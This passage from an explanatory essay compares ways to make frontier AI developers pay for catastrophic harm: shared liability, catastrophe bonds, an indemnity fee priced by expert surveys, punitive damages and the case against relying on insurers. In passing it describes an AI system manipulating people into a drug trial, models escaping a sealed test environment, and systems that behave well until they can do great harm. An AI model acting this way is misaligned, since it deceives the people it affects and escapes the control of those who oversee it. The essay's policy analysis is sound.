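| E | 10% | 10% | 10% | $20 billion |

If D could raise only $15 billion, the others would also have to cover the $15 billion it couldn't pay, and B's bill would rise to about $98 billion. One bankruptcy could lead to several, especially if the disaster had already driven away the industry's customers and investors. Legislators could limit each company's bill, but victims would then bear the rest.

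Careful firms would pay for careless ones under this formula. D could have the best safety team in the industry and still owe $30 billion, because computing power and revenue measure a firm's size rather than its safety. Friedman wants less risky firms to pay less, which would also require some kind of safety rating. If a good rating halved D's weight in the formula, D would owe about $16 billion and its rivals would owe more. Friedman also warns that a rule based on parameter counts can soon miss newer models that are smaller but just as dangerous, and a payment formula based on them could have the same flaw.

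Making rivals pay for one another's failures is meant to give them a reason to prevent those failures. Suppose A has a 1% chance each year of causing the $300 billion disaster, and a precaution costing $800 million a year would halve that chance. A can lose only $100 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $500 million a year. That is $300 million less than the precaution costs, so A refuses. But the precaution would also save A's four rivals an expected $1 billion a year between them. B alone would save $450 million, so it would come out ahead even if it paid the $300 million shortfall itself, though each rival would prefer another to pay.

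Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools that detect or restrain dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Under shared liability, a developer that gave such a tool away would reduce its own exposure to other companies' accidents.

Friedman also expects developers to form a mutual to insure themselves against these bills, as large law firms do for malpractice claims. The mutual could sell basic cover to members that met minimum safety standards and further layers of cover to those that exceeded them. Unlike Trout, he would leave developers free to find another arrangement, because they know more than regulators about their own systems and can act faster.

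The government would have to pass a detailed law before it could rely on developers to monitor one another. The law would have to settle who belongs to the scheme and which events trigger it, which Friedman lists among the design questions in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*. It would also have to set the formula for each developer's share of the losses. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for the safety agreements. The law would probably also need to stop a rich parent company from escaping its share by putting its AI business in a subsidiary with few assets.

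These proposals matter only if courts hold developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would add a rule making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

Sharing losses could make A less careful, since B, C, D and E would pay part of the damages it owes. Friedman's simplest answer is to make A spend everything it has before the others pay anything. A would then have as much to lose as it does now, and its rivals, rather than its victims, would bear the losses it couldn't cover.

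But he is not sure that bankrupting A would be wise. A might be close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company or a foreign competitor. He considers making the rivals pay before A goes bankrupt, either once damages pass a fixed sum or a set percentage of what A can afford, or when an official decides they should. The rivals' money could be a loan that A had to repay, and A could lose access to government grants. These exceptions are risky because a developer that expected an official to consider it too valuable to lose would be in much the same position as one that expected a bailout.

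Friedman also argues that some moral hazard could be useful, because developers that saw a rival becoming reckless would put more pressure on it. They would certainly want to, but they may not be able to. State regulators supervise insurers and can intervene before one fails, whereas a developer can't inspect a rival's laboratory or delay its next model without the rival's consent, which the rival has commercial reasons to refuse. The scheme would be more convincing if developers also had to belong to a mutual that could impose conditions on them. That would make it similar to Trout's plan.

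The combined wealth of the industry also limits what it can pay. Weil estimates in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that holding several parties jointly liable raises the largest loss they can pay less than tenfold. Five developers as rich as A could together pay $500 billion, which would cover this disaster but not one as costly as the coronavirus pandemic.

### Selling the risk to investors

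Investors already cover some of the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes through catastrophe bonds. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes the same for AI. A developer would set up a separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, to hold the investors' money (the principal) in safe assets that it could sell quickly. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. If an event met the bond's definition of a disaster, the vehicle would release some or all of the principal to pay for the damage. Otherwise investors would get the principal back when the bond ended.

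Investors in a three-year bond with a principal of $100 million and a 12% annual coupon would collect $36 million in coupons and recover their principal if no disaster happened. If one happened in the second year, they could lose the whole principal. The vehicle that issued the bond already holds the cash, so payment does not depend on an insurer or a rival developer staying solvent.

Reti and Weil consider several kinds of trigger, the event that releases the money. A court award against the developer would be accurate, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would release money faster but might poorly reflect the harm done. A third kind would pay out when AI losses across the industry passed a certain level. Nobody would have to prove which company was responsible, but each developer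 would have less reason to be careful because its rivals' accidents would count too.

They suggest combining the first two. A measurable event would move the money into escrow, where neither side could use it, and a court ruling on liability would then release it. The second step is useful in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which did no substantial harm but could have cost investors their principal under a bond that paid whenever a model broke into an outside system.

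Someone would still have to certify the first step. A seismograph can show whether an earthquake was strong enough to trigger a payout, but much of the evidence about an escaped model would be in the developer's records. The developer would want the bond to pay and the investors would not, so neither could be the one to certify it. Reti and Weil call for independent audits of the trigger but don't name a body to rule on it. A public agency would be a reasonable choice, though it would need the power to demand the developer's records.

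The price will affect developers' conduct only if it depends on their safety. Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. A developer with a poor rating would pay a surcharge on its coupon. The index could draw on methods from organisations that already test models for dangerous abilities, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and accept outside audits, because investors would otherwise have little information for judging those risks.

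Reti and Weil estimate the coupon in two steps. They assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year to disasters. To this they add four to six times the expected loss, because investors want extra pay for a risk that nobody understands well:

Coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

They then suppose that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year. At those rates, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350–500 million of principal. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if investors gained confidence or governments required the bonds. The 2% is their own assumption, so the estimate is more useful for understanding the pricing than for predicting the market's size.

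The initial sum is small for a scheme meant to cover losses that insurers won't. The first bonds would provide five developers together with no more coverage than Trout thinks one of them might get from ordinary insurers. Even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

The effect on developers' conduct would also be weak at first. If a developer with $100 million of bonds paid 10% a year with an excellent safety rating and 14% with a poor one, the better rating would save it $4 million a year. That is about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in summer 2026. Publishing the index might matter more than the surcharge, since customers, regulators and insurers could all use it.

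Investors also have reason to hesitate before buying AI bonds. They like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. A disaster large enough to trigger an AI bond would probably also send AI shares down, so investors who owned both would lose money on both. Reti and Weil reply that a fund could buy the bonds and also bet against technology shares, since the bet would make money in the same disaster. That could work, but such bets lose money whenever technology shares rise, so investors who used them would probably demand a higher coupon.

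If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could equally have distrusted the trigger or disliked the link with the stock market. A successful sale would be more informative, particularly if investors charged some developers much more than others.

Developers could issue such bonds voluntarily, so the government doesn't have to do much to permit them. It could also require a minimum amount as a condition of a licence to operate, but that would make sense only if the market could supply that amount. For very large losses, it probably couldn't.

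### A fee before training begins

Developers, insurers and investors can pay for a disaster only if the economy and legal system survive it. Trout designed his 2024 plan for disasters that would destroy either one. To train a model above a certain size, a developer would have to pay the government an indemnity fee, and the government would agree to cover the developer's liability for specified disasters. Even if a disaster left nobody to compensate, the fee would have taxed the developer for the risk.

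Trout would base the fee on how much harm each disaster would do, as estimated by a government agency, and how likely it is, as estimated by a survey of experts. If the agency estimated that a disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and the survey put the chance that a planned model would cause it at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $1 billion. If a safer design halved that chance, the fee would fall to $500 million. The developer would therefore save money by making a disaster less likely, even though it could never pay for the damage.

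However, Trout's sample survey question concerns the likelihood of disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on that would have the same flaw as the nuclear indemnity fee, because careful and careless developers with equally large models would pay the same. The survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions. The fee is also due for each training run, but some of the most important decisions come later, such as how to guard the finished model and whom to give it to, so a second payment before release would help.

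Government would have to do more under this plan than under the other two. Officials would choose the disasters, put a value on them, run the survey, collect the fees and guarantee the indemnity. Trout still thinks this would be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer and estimate the risks themselves, because the survey would draw on what developers already know. Developers could reveal how dangerous they thought a technique was without disclosing the technique.

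### Paying experts to tell the truth

The survey would include developers, even though a low estimate could reduce their fees. To encourage honesty, Trout proposes paying all participants according to Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Prelec published in 2004 for questions whose answers nobody can check.

Each person answers two questions: what they believe, and what percentage of the others will give each answer. The first part of the score is high if a person's answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions about the group. In its usual form, the score is:

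Score = ln(actual share giving your answer ÷ average predicted share) + prediction score

The average is a geometric mean, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The prediction score is the sum, over all possible answers, of the actual share multiplied by ln(predicted share / actual share). A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less.

Suppose the survey question is whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a particular disaster. Everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. People who say yes score ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41, and people who say no score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. Everyone also loses about 0.03 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.38 and −0.16. The agency would convert these points into money.

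The method assumes that people use their own opinions to guess what others think. An expert who thinks the risk is high will suspect that others have seen the same warning signs, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts. An honest "yes" therefore gives her the better expected score. If she thinks the risk is low, the same reasoning favours an honest "no".

But this holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest too. If everyone agreed to say no and to predict a unanimous no, each would score zero, which is also the average score for honest answers in the example. The group would therefore lose nothing by lying, and developers would pay lower fees. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure most of the people surveyed were independent experts. He would also stop participants from running their own polls of the experts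 just before the survey, because their predictions are supposed to reflect their own private information.

A developer might also lie on its own. A reward of $1 million would not persuade it to answer honestly if a false answer cut its fee by $50 million. Trout suggests either much larger rewards or leaving each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee. The second option removes a developer's reason to understate the danger, but gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger if its answers still raise its competitors' fees. Trout says this effect would discourage developers from colluding. The safest course would be to give developers' answers little weight in any developer's fee, though that would waste some of the information the survey is meant to collect.

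*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind. It finds the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, and concludes that they cannot yet be recommended for policy. Most experiments on Bayesian Truth Serum did not really test the scoring rule, because the researchers just told participants that honesty would earn them the most money. That instruction alone seems to help. In one experiment, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate said 77%, while people who actually had to give donated 44%. People who were asked the hypothetical question after being told that honesty would earn them the most money said 47%.

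Sophisticated companies would be less likely to trust the instruction. Lehmann describes another experiment, in which volunteers played a simple game many times under a related method called peer prediction and could see what each combination of answers would pay. They quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while a group paid a flat fee was more honest. The researchers had made the game unusually easy to cheat at, but a few frontier developers answering similar questions every year would also have time to learn to coordinate.

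The theory also assumes that the people surveyed don't care how their answers are used. Developers would care, and so would many independent experts. An expert who wanted AI development to slow down, for example, could exaggerate the danger to raise fees. Most versions of the theory also assume that people start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen, which doesn't describe the debate about AI risk well. Even if everyone answered honestly, they could all be wrong. Trout himself calls for more tests of the method.

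### Matching money for safety research

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, which developers underfund. Developers would choose projects and contribute to them, and the government would top up the contributions through a rule called quadratic financing, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

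Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If four developers give $1 million each, the square roots of their contributions, counted in millions, add up to 4. The square of 4 is 16, so the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives the whole $4 million, the square root is 2 and its square is 4, so the project gets $4 million and the government pays nothing. The rule treats wide support as evidence that a project would benefit the whole industry.

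The matching also offsets each developer's incentive to give too little. If four developers each give $1 million, one that adds another dollar raises the project's total by about $4. If that developer gets only a quarter of the project's benefit, the matching makes up for the three quarters that go to its competitors. In theory, developers then keep contributing until another dollar of research is worth one dollar to them as a group.

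A developer could defeat the rule by splitting its gift. If it sent $4 million through four subsidiaries that appeared to be separate companies, the project would be worth $16 million under the rule instead of $4 million. Developers could also agree to support one another's favourite projects. Trout recognises both dangers, which should be easier to police among a few possible donors than in a public appeal.

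The matching could also be expensive for the government. If five developers gave $100 million each to one project, it would receive $2.5 billion, $2 billion of it from the government. The government would need to cap its matching funds, which would weaken the incentive. Trout thinks projects would need very little vetting, because developers would support whatever they expected to reduce their fees. But developers might also support a project because it made their models more useful to customers, so officials would still have to check that the public was paying for safety.

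### Charging developers for near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes a different way to make developers pay for disasters that nobody could pay for afterwards. Courts would charge developers for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident revealed it. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky new drug can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates some into taking part, and they suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate the patients. Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, because a system willing to deceive people might have done something far worse.

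Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the harm expected, when the developer trained or released the system, from disasters too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is all the harm from the system that ordinary damages can be expected to cover. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the risk of such a disaster. It equals 1 if precautions that halved the harm to the victim would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they would cut it by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure across all the harm in CT.

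Suppose the drug-trial system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so N is $1 billion. One patient lost $2 million of the $100 million total, so her share of N is 2%, or $20 million. If EP is 1 for her injury and the average is 0.5, her share doubles to $40 million. Weil acknowledges that without this adjustment, a developer could save money by suppressing small, embarrassing accidents while leaving the larger danger in place.

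Ordinary insurance would still cover smaller losses. Gabriel Weil says in an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, so punitive damages would deal with risks above that. If a developer could show it had $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to $100 billion.

Trout has four objections to punitive damages for a disaster that did not happen. They would be unprecedented and might be unconstitutional. Small accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to find. Courts would make rough and inconsistent estimates. And developers might decide that a good legal team is a better investment than safety.

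Weil largely accepts the first point. Punitive damages now require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to ordinary damages. The patient's $40 million would be twenty times her loss. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, but no statute could override the constitutional limit.

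He is more confident in his answer on inconsistency. He argues that juries would hear experts from both sides, and that their errors would matter little unless they were consistently too high or too low, because developers would respond to what they expected to pay on average. The objection also applies to Trout's plan, because the survey needs an estimate of the same unrealised danger. A court would at least have evidence from a real failure, including the developer's internal documents. The advantage of the fee is that a developer would know the price before it acted and couldn't reduce it by winning a lawsuit.

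The lack of near misses is a more serious problem. If 1,000 near misses occur for every disaster, a developer that could pay up to $10 billion for each could in theory pay for a $10 trillion disaster in advance. If there are ten, the same method would cover only $100 billion. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that AI systems give some warning, but they are weak evidence about dangers that come without warning, such as a system that behaves well until it can do great harm. Trout's fee does not depend on accidents, so it could apply to such a system if the experts foresaw the danger.

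In a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for February, Weil was still promoting his plan, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. An economic model by Chen partly supports the idea. In the model, making AI companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can benefit society. But when companies can direct research specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best result, and regulation that limits those risks can do better.

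Other lawyers would rely mainly on regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, still considers it urgent to regulate before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts empowered to investigate developers and reduce the risks. Weil partly agrees, saying that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to consider approving AI models before release, as they do with new drugs.

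## The case against relying on insurers

Like Ramakrishnan, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) want governments to regulate AI before it does harm. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, they base their case on insurers' record. Daniel Schwarcz is a professor of insurance law, and Josephine Wolff is a cybersecurity scholar who has written a book on cyber insurance. They expect insurers to help AI companies pay for lawsuits and avoid them, but not to make AI safer. Their main evidence is that cyber insurers mostly didn't make computer networks more secure, though officials once hoped they would.

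This objection is to relying on insurers for prevention, and it would hold even if cover were plentiful. Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to meet the need for AI cover, but Kenneth Abraham also wrote, with Schwarcz, one of the main critiques of the idea that insurers can act as regulators. These positions are compatible because an insurer can pay every claim without having prevented any of the accidents.

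### Undoing the harm that insurance causes

Abraham and Schwarcz criticise an idea they call the "regulation thesis". Trout borrows the term for the claim that insurance can have a net regulatory effect. Critics answer that most of what insurers do only limits damage that insurance itself has caused.

A developer whose policy has a $10 million deductible must pay the first $10 million of any claim. That gives it a reason to avoid small accidents, but it had the same reason before it bought the policy. Abraham and Schwarcz therefore treat a deductible as the absence of insurance, not as a way of supervising the developer. Trout concedes that they have a point, but replies that even a small deductible can have a large effect because people don't respond in proportion to how much cover they have. He cites a well-known experiment on health insurance. But at best a deductible restores the care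 that the developer would have taken without insurance.

To do better, an insurer has to know of a precaution that the customer is neglecting, persuade the customer to adopt it, and profit from the result. In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Avraham and Porat doubt that insurers have even the motive, arguing that insurers as a group can gain from danger. When cyber insurers reimburse a ransom, the money helps hackers attack more companies, and those companies then want insurance. Trout notes that others dispute this theory, and cites Abraham and Schwarcz's article. Most sceptics' arguments require only that preventing accidents is often too difficult or too expensive to be worth an insurer's while.

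### What officials expected of cyber insurers

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law, the first in America to require companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned that a company had lost their data could sue it, and insurers began to sell cover for the legal costs and settlements. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute that put a breached company's average legal spending at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach and $170,000 for notification. So insurers had a reason from the start to treat a breach as more a legal problem than a technical one.

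In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to work out what was holding back the cyber insurance market. Officials wanted the market to grow because they thought insurance would improve security. Insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and give discounts to customers that installed them. They could also change their terms every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass. Ben-Shahar and Logue likewise argue, in an article for the Cato Institute, that government regulators have no informational advantage on average and "are not paid for performance".

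Cyber insurance has grown and now covers ransomware and regulatory investigations as well as stolen data. But Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers never identified a set of effective defences to encourage through discounts. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the size of the increases shows how little insurers had understood about predicting or preventing such attacks.

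### Questionnaires and competition

A company applying for cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about whether it encrypts its data, updates its software, has a plan for responding to attacks and uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A company can answer yes to everything and still be easy to break into if, for example, it encrypted its data badly or forgot to turn on multi-factor authentication for some old accounts. An insurer could find such weaknesses by testing the network and continuing to monitor it, but most do not.

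Most insurers can't tell good security from bad, so they set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. This may be accurate enough to keep the insurer solvent. But if two hospitals of the same size pay the same premium, and one spends an extra million dollars on security, most of the benefit goes to its insurer. The hospital therefore has less reason to spend the money than it would without insurance.

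Competition makes insurers less demanding. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe pressure from brokers and customers to keep assessments short and unintrusive. Insurers have tried working with technology firms that could examine customers more closely, but many have kept using questionnaires because an insurer that insists on a technical examination can lose customers to one that doesn't.

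Insurers also don't always know what to require. Many insist on firewalls, encryption and multi-factor authentication, but they often lack good evidence about which of these prevent the most losses. Their claims records should provide that evidence, but they don't always show which defences were working when the attack happened, partly because of lawyers the insurers themselves provide.

### Why insurers rarely see the report

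For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic investigators who work out how a breach happened. American law lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, along with documents prepared because a lawsuit seems likely. After a breach, the company's lawyer often hires the investigators so that their findings are protected as part of the legal work. CrowdStrike, a large security firm, reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

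Lawyers also try to keep damaging findings off paper. They frequently tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and they withhold the conclusions from most of the client's staff. Increasingly, they ask for no final report. One lawyer recalled a preliminary report that described "a pervasive culture of non-compliance" at the company, a finding that would have been very useful both to people suing the company and to people trying to fix it.

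Insurers cover the cost of these investigations but almost never receive the written findings. Usually the lawyers answer some factual questions by telephone. One broker described slide presentations that insurers were not allowed to photograph or keep. An underwriter who had rebuilt a company's approach to ransomware after the losses of 2020 admitted that it came "from my understanding and not from real data".

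Insurers accept this partly because they would also pay for any later lawsuit, so a report that helped the claimant would cost them money. Several people said that insurers feared losing customers if they demanded more, and one insurer said that most of the industry wouldn't know how to read a forensic report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) quotes official American guidance that names "learning and improving" among the most important parts of responding to an incident, but lawyers and insurers had set up a process that allowed little learning.

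Some insurers were starting to resist. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and another had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report. A lawyer said insurers asked for reports on claims worth millions of dollars but not on smaller ones.

The interviews are good evidence of how information gets lost, but they can't show how secure the same companies would have been without insurance. An uninsured company that expected a lawsuit would also have wanted a lawyer to control the investigation, so part of the problem comes from liability. Insurers made it worse by routinely bringing in lawyers early.

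### From cyber insurance to AI

Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers may handle some AI risks well, such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and could be common enough for insurers to learn from. They are more pessimistic about chatbots, AI agents and possible catastrophes, where they expect the problems of cyber insurance to return in a worse form.

The first objection is that most insurers don't employ the technical specialists needed to examine an AI system, and the people who know a frontier model best work for its developer. Even among companies that use the technology, only 20% were confident that they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks, according to a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Accenture. With so little agreement on what makes AI safe, an insurer has no sound basis for charging one developer less than another.

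Experience will not necessarily close the gap, because AI changes faster than insurers can collect data on losses. Last year's accidents may be a poor guide to a model that can do things its predecessor couldn't. Many accidents will also stay hidden, since companies have few incentives to publicise their failures. If a hacker uses a chatbot to write malicious software, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI played any part. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many AI accidents might be easier to predict than cyber attacks, because they involve no attacker who deliberately changes methods. But they think the speed of AI development cancels most of this advantage.

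Critics expect insurers to exclude catastrophic losses or limit how much cover they sell for them. Cyber insurers already do both, because so many of their customers depend on Windows and Amazon's cloud service that one failure could lead to many claims at once. Businesses now depend on a few AI models in much the same way. An insurer that has excluded a disaster has no financial reason to prevent it. CSIS, which wants insurance to work, says insurers are already "regulating by withdrawal".

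Finally, insurers care about harm only if somebody can make their customers pay for it, and with AI that is uncertain. Geistfeld reports that many scholars of accident law think victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a defect, because AI systems' decisions are so hard to trace. When a Californian working group suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs, Weil and Arnold (2025) replied that insurance probably would not work without liability. Weil supports AI insurance, so both sides of the debate share this premise.

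Schwarcz and Wolff fear that an insurer in this position would rely on lawyers and on symbolic safeguards that look impressive in court.

### Mandatory reports and direct safety rules

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to make AI companies report harm and to experiment early with compulsory audits and tests. They welcome California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. An earlier bill, vetoed by the governor, relied more on liability. Schwarcz and Wolff want to avoid the delay that occurred in cybersecurity, where Congress passed a broad law on incident reporting only in 2022, twenty years after California's law on data breaches. They argue that insurers would also know more about which cyber defences work if the government had started earlier.

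Schwarcz and colleagues also propose a remedy for the missing forensic reports. They would protect the confidentiality of work done in response to an attack, whether or not a lawyer supervised it, and in exchange require the company to disclose specific evidence about what happened. Applied to AI, this would let engineers write frankly about an accident while victims and regulators still learned the facts.

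Unlike an insurer, a regulator can demand a developer's records without worrying about losing a customer. But Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require. A regulator also needs penalties large enough to deter developers. S.B. 53 caps the penalty at $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes at the rate Reuters reported for the summer of 2026.

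Neither side has properly compared insurers with regulators. Cyber insurers fell short of officials' hopes in 2012, but that doesn't show that a regulator would have done better. Trout acknowledges that he doesn't compare insurance in detail with licensing or direct supervision. The sceptics' call for compulsory incident reports is easier to accept than the rest of their programme, because a government that wanted to rely on insurers would need those reports too.

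### The multi-factor authentication example

It is unclear how much credit insurers deserve for the spread of multi-factor authentication, which defenders of insurance can cite as a success in cybersecurity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that insurers grew nervous about cyber risk in the 2010s because they couldn't assess it, and that measures such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers demand it, but companies facing more attacks also had their own reasons to adopt it.

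Multi-factor authentication was also an easy precaution for insurers to spread, because it was cheap, already existed, and clearly made stolen passwords less useful. Few precautions for frontier AI are as well understood, though protecting a finished model from theft may come close, since much of that is ordinary computer security.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a harder case. OpenAI could have stated in good faith on an insurer's form that its test environment was sealed. To check this, the insurer would have needed people able to attack the environment themselves, and even they might have missed the flaw that let the models out.

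### Large policies and small ones

In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout agrees that insurers can fail and argues for "engagement and intervention" rather than "blind optimism". In his broader research, he finds that insurers make far more effort with large commercial customers than with small ones, because studying each customer is costly.

The premiums he reports show why this matters. A $5 million cyber policy at 0.5% of the limit brings in $25,000 a year. If a thorough technical examination cost $50,000, the insurer would lose money on it even if the customer never made a claim. A $2 billion policy for a frontier developer at 6% of the limit would bring in $120 million a year. The insurer could employ twenty specialists at $1 million each, all for one customer, and spend only a sixth of the premium. (The cost of the examination and the specialists'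 pay are invented.)

So the shortage of expertise in cyber insurance does not carry over directly to insuring a handful of developers. An insurer with that much money could hire from the laboratories or pay outside testers. It would also avoid a problem that Schwarcz and Wolff raise about AI insurance in general, where the risk is spread over so many kinds of policy that no department learns much about it. But it would need access to unreleased models and internal records, and would have to make that access a condition of the policy.

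Whether an insurer could insist on that depends on the market. In a voluntary market with five possible customers, a developer would have more bargaining power than any buyer of cyber insurance, because it could leave and carry on uninsured, while the insurer might lose a fifth of its premiums. The sceptics' point about competition is therefore a strong argument against leaving AI insurance to the market. It is a much weaker argument against Trout's mandate with a single insurer, although the developers would own the insurer he prefers.

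Trout's plan also deals with two of the other premises, because it would make developers strictly liable and forbid insurers from excluding named catastrophes. A government that required insurance without either measure would probably get the result that Schwarcz and Wolff predict.

The secrecy of investigations into cyber incidents carries over almost entirely to AI. A developer whose model had killed people would face far larger lawsuits than most hacked companies, and it would hold nearly all the evidence. Strict liability would make proof of carelessness less damaging, but the developer could still want to hide whether its model had caused the harm, and its insurer would share that interest. The insurer would probably see the investigators' report, since cyber insurers already ask for reports on their largest claims, but other developers and the public might not. Only a legal duty to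 disclose would fix this, so even supporters of insurance have reason to back the sceptics' proposal for one.

Liability could make a wealthy AI developer more careful even if its insurers did little. Schwarcz and Wolff expect liability to achieve little because its effect on developers will depend on their insurers. That is reasonable for a business whose policy would pay most of a judgment, but less convincing for wealthy developers. If a court ordered OpenAI to pay $10 billion, the $300 million of insurance it reportedly had in 2025 would cover 3% of it.

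The pace of change remains a problem under any form of insurance. An insurer of frontier developers would have almost no claims to study, whereas cyber insurers had thousands, even if each year's attacks differed from the last. Yearly renewals may also be too slow for companies that can release several models in a year, although they looked quick compared with government regulation in 2012. The insurer would therefore have to review each important release. With no record of catastrophes to learn from, its specialists would have to judge whether a new model was dangerous and whether the precautions they demanded would make any difference.

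## Can insurers price a catastrophe that has not happened?

An insurer of frontier developers would have to set a premium before any of them had caused a catastrophe. If it charged too little, it could not pay the victims when one happened. A government that sold a guarantee would have the same problem setting its fee. Abraham and Sharkey are confident in the market partly because insurers have learned to price new dangers before, while Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurers learned far too little.

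This disagreement comes partly from two meanings of "price". One is collecting enough from the whole industry to pay claims, which an insurer can do even if it can't tell which customers are riskier. The other is charging a careless developer more than a careful one, which is harder but is the only kind of pricing that rewards care.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The table applies these criteria, as CSIS lists them, to the kind of policy Trout proposes, which has a $2 billion limit and covers only named catastrophes.

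| Criterion | What an insurer hopes for | A $2 billion catastrophe policy |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Partly, since developers choose how much risk to run and terrorists choose when to strike |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst claim has a known ceiling | Yes for one policy, but several could pay out at once |
| Average loss | A typical claim has a known cost | Most claims would probably reach the limit |
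| Loss frequency | Past claims show how often to expect new ones | No |
| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | No, unless developers open their records |
| Adequate premiums | Customers can afford a premium that covers the cost | Yes for the largest developers |
| Acceptable limits | The cover is large enough to be useful | Doubtful, because the worst losses are far larger |
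| Public policy | Society has no objection to the cover | Disputed, because of moral hazard |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover | Yes for accidents |

In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in general, using a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. CSIS reports the results inconsistently. In one place its paper lists three criteria that AI fails, five under strain and one that it meets, but in another it describes all six criteria other than the failures as at risk. Both versions include maximum possible loss and information asymmetry among the failures, but the third failure is average loss in one and loss frequency in the other.

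A policy that covers only catastrophes avoids some of these problems. Ordinary AI claims have no typical size. CSIS contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer that covers only catastrophes can assume that nearly every claim will be a total loss, for which it would pay the full policy limit.

Information asymmetry is more serious because it leads to adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. Suppose four developers each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim and a fifth has a 3% chance. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each of them at least $20 million a year to cover its expected claims. The four careful developers would pay twice their own expected claims, so they have a reason to leave. If they do, the insurer must charge the remaining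 one at least $60 million a year. A mandate would keep the careful developers in the pool, but they would then subsidise the reckless one.

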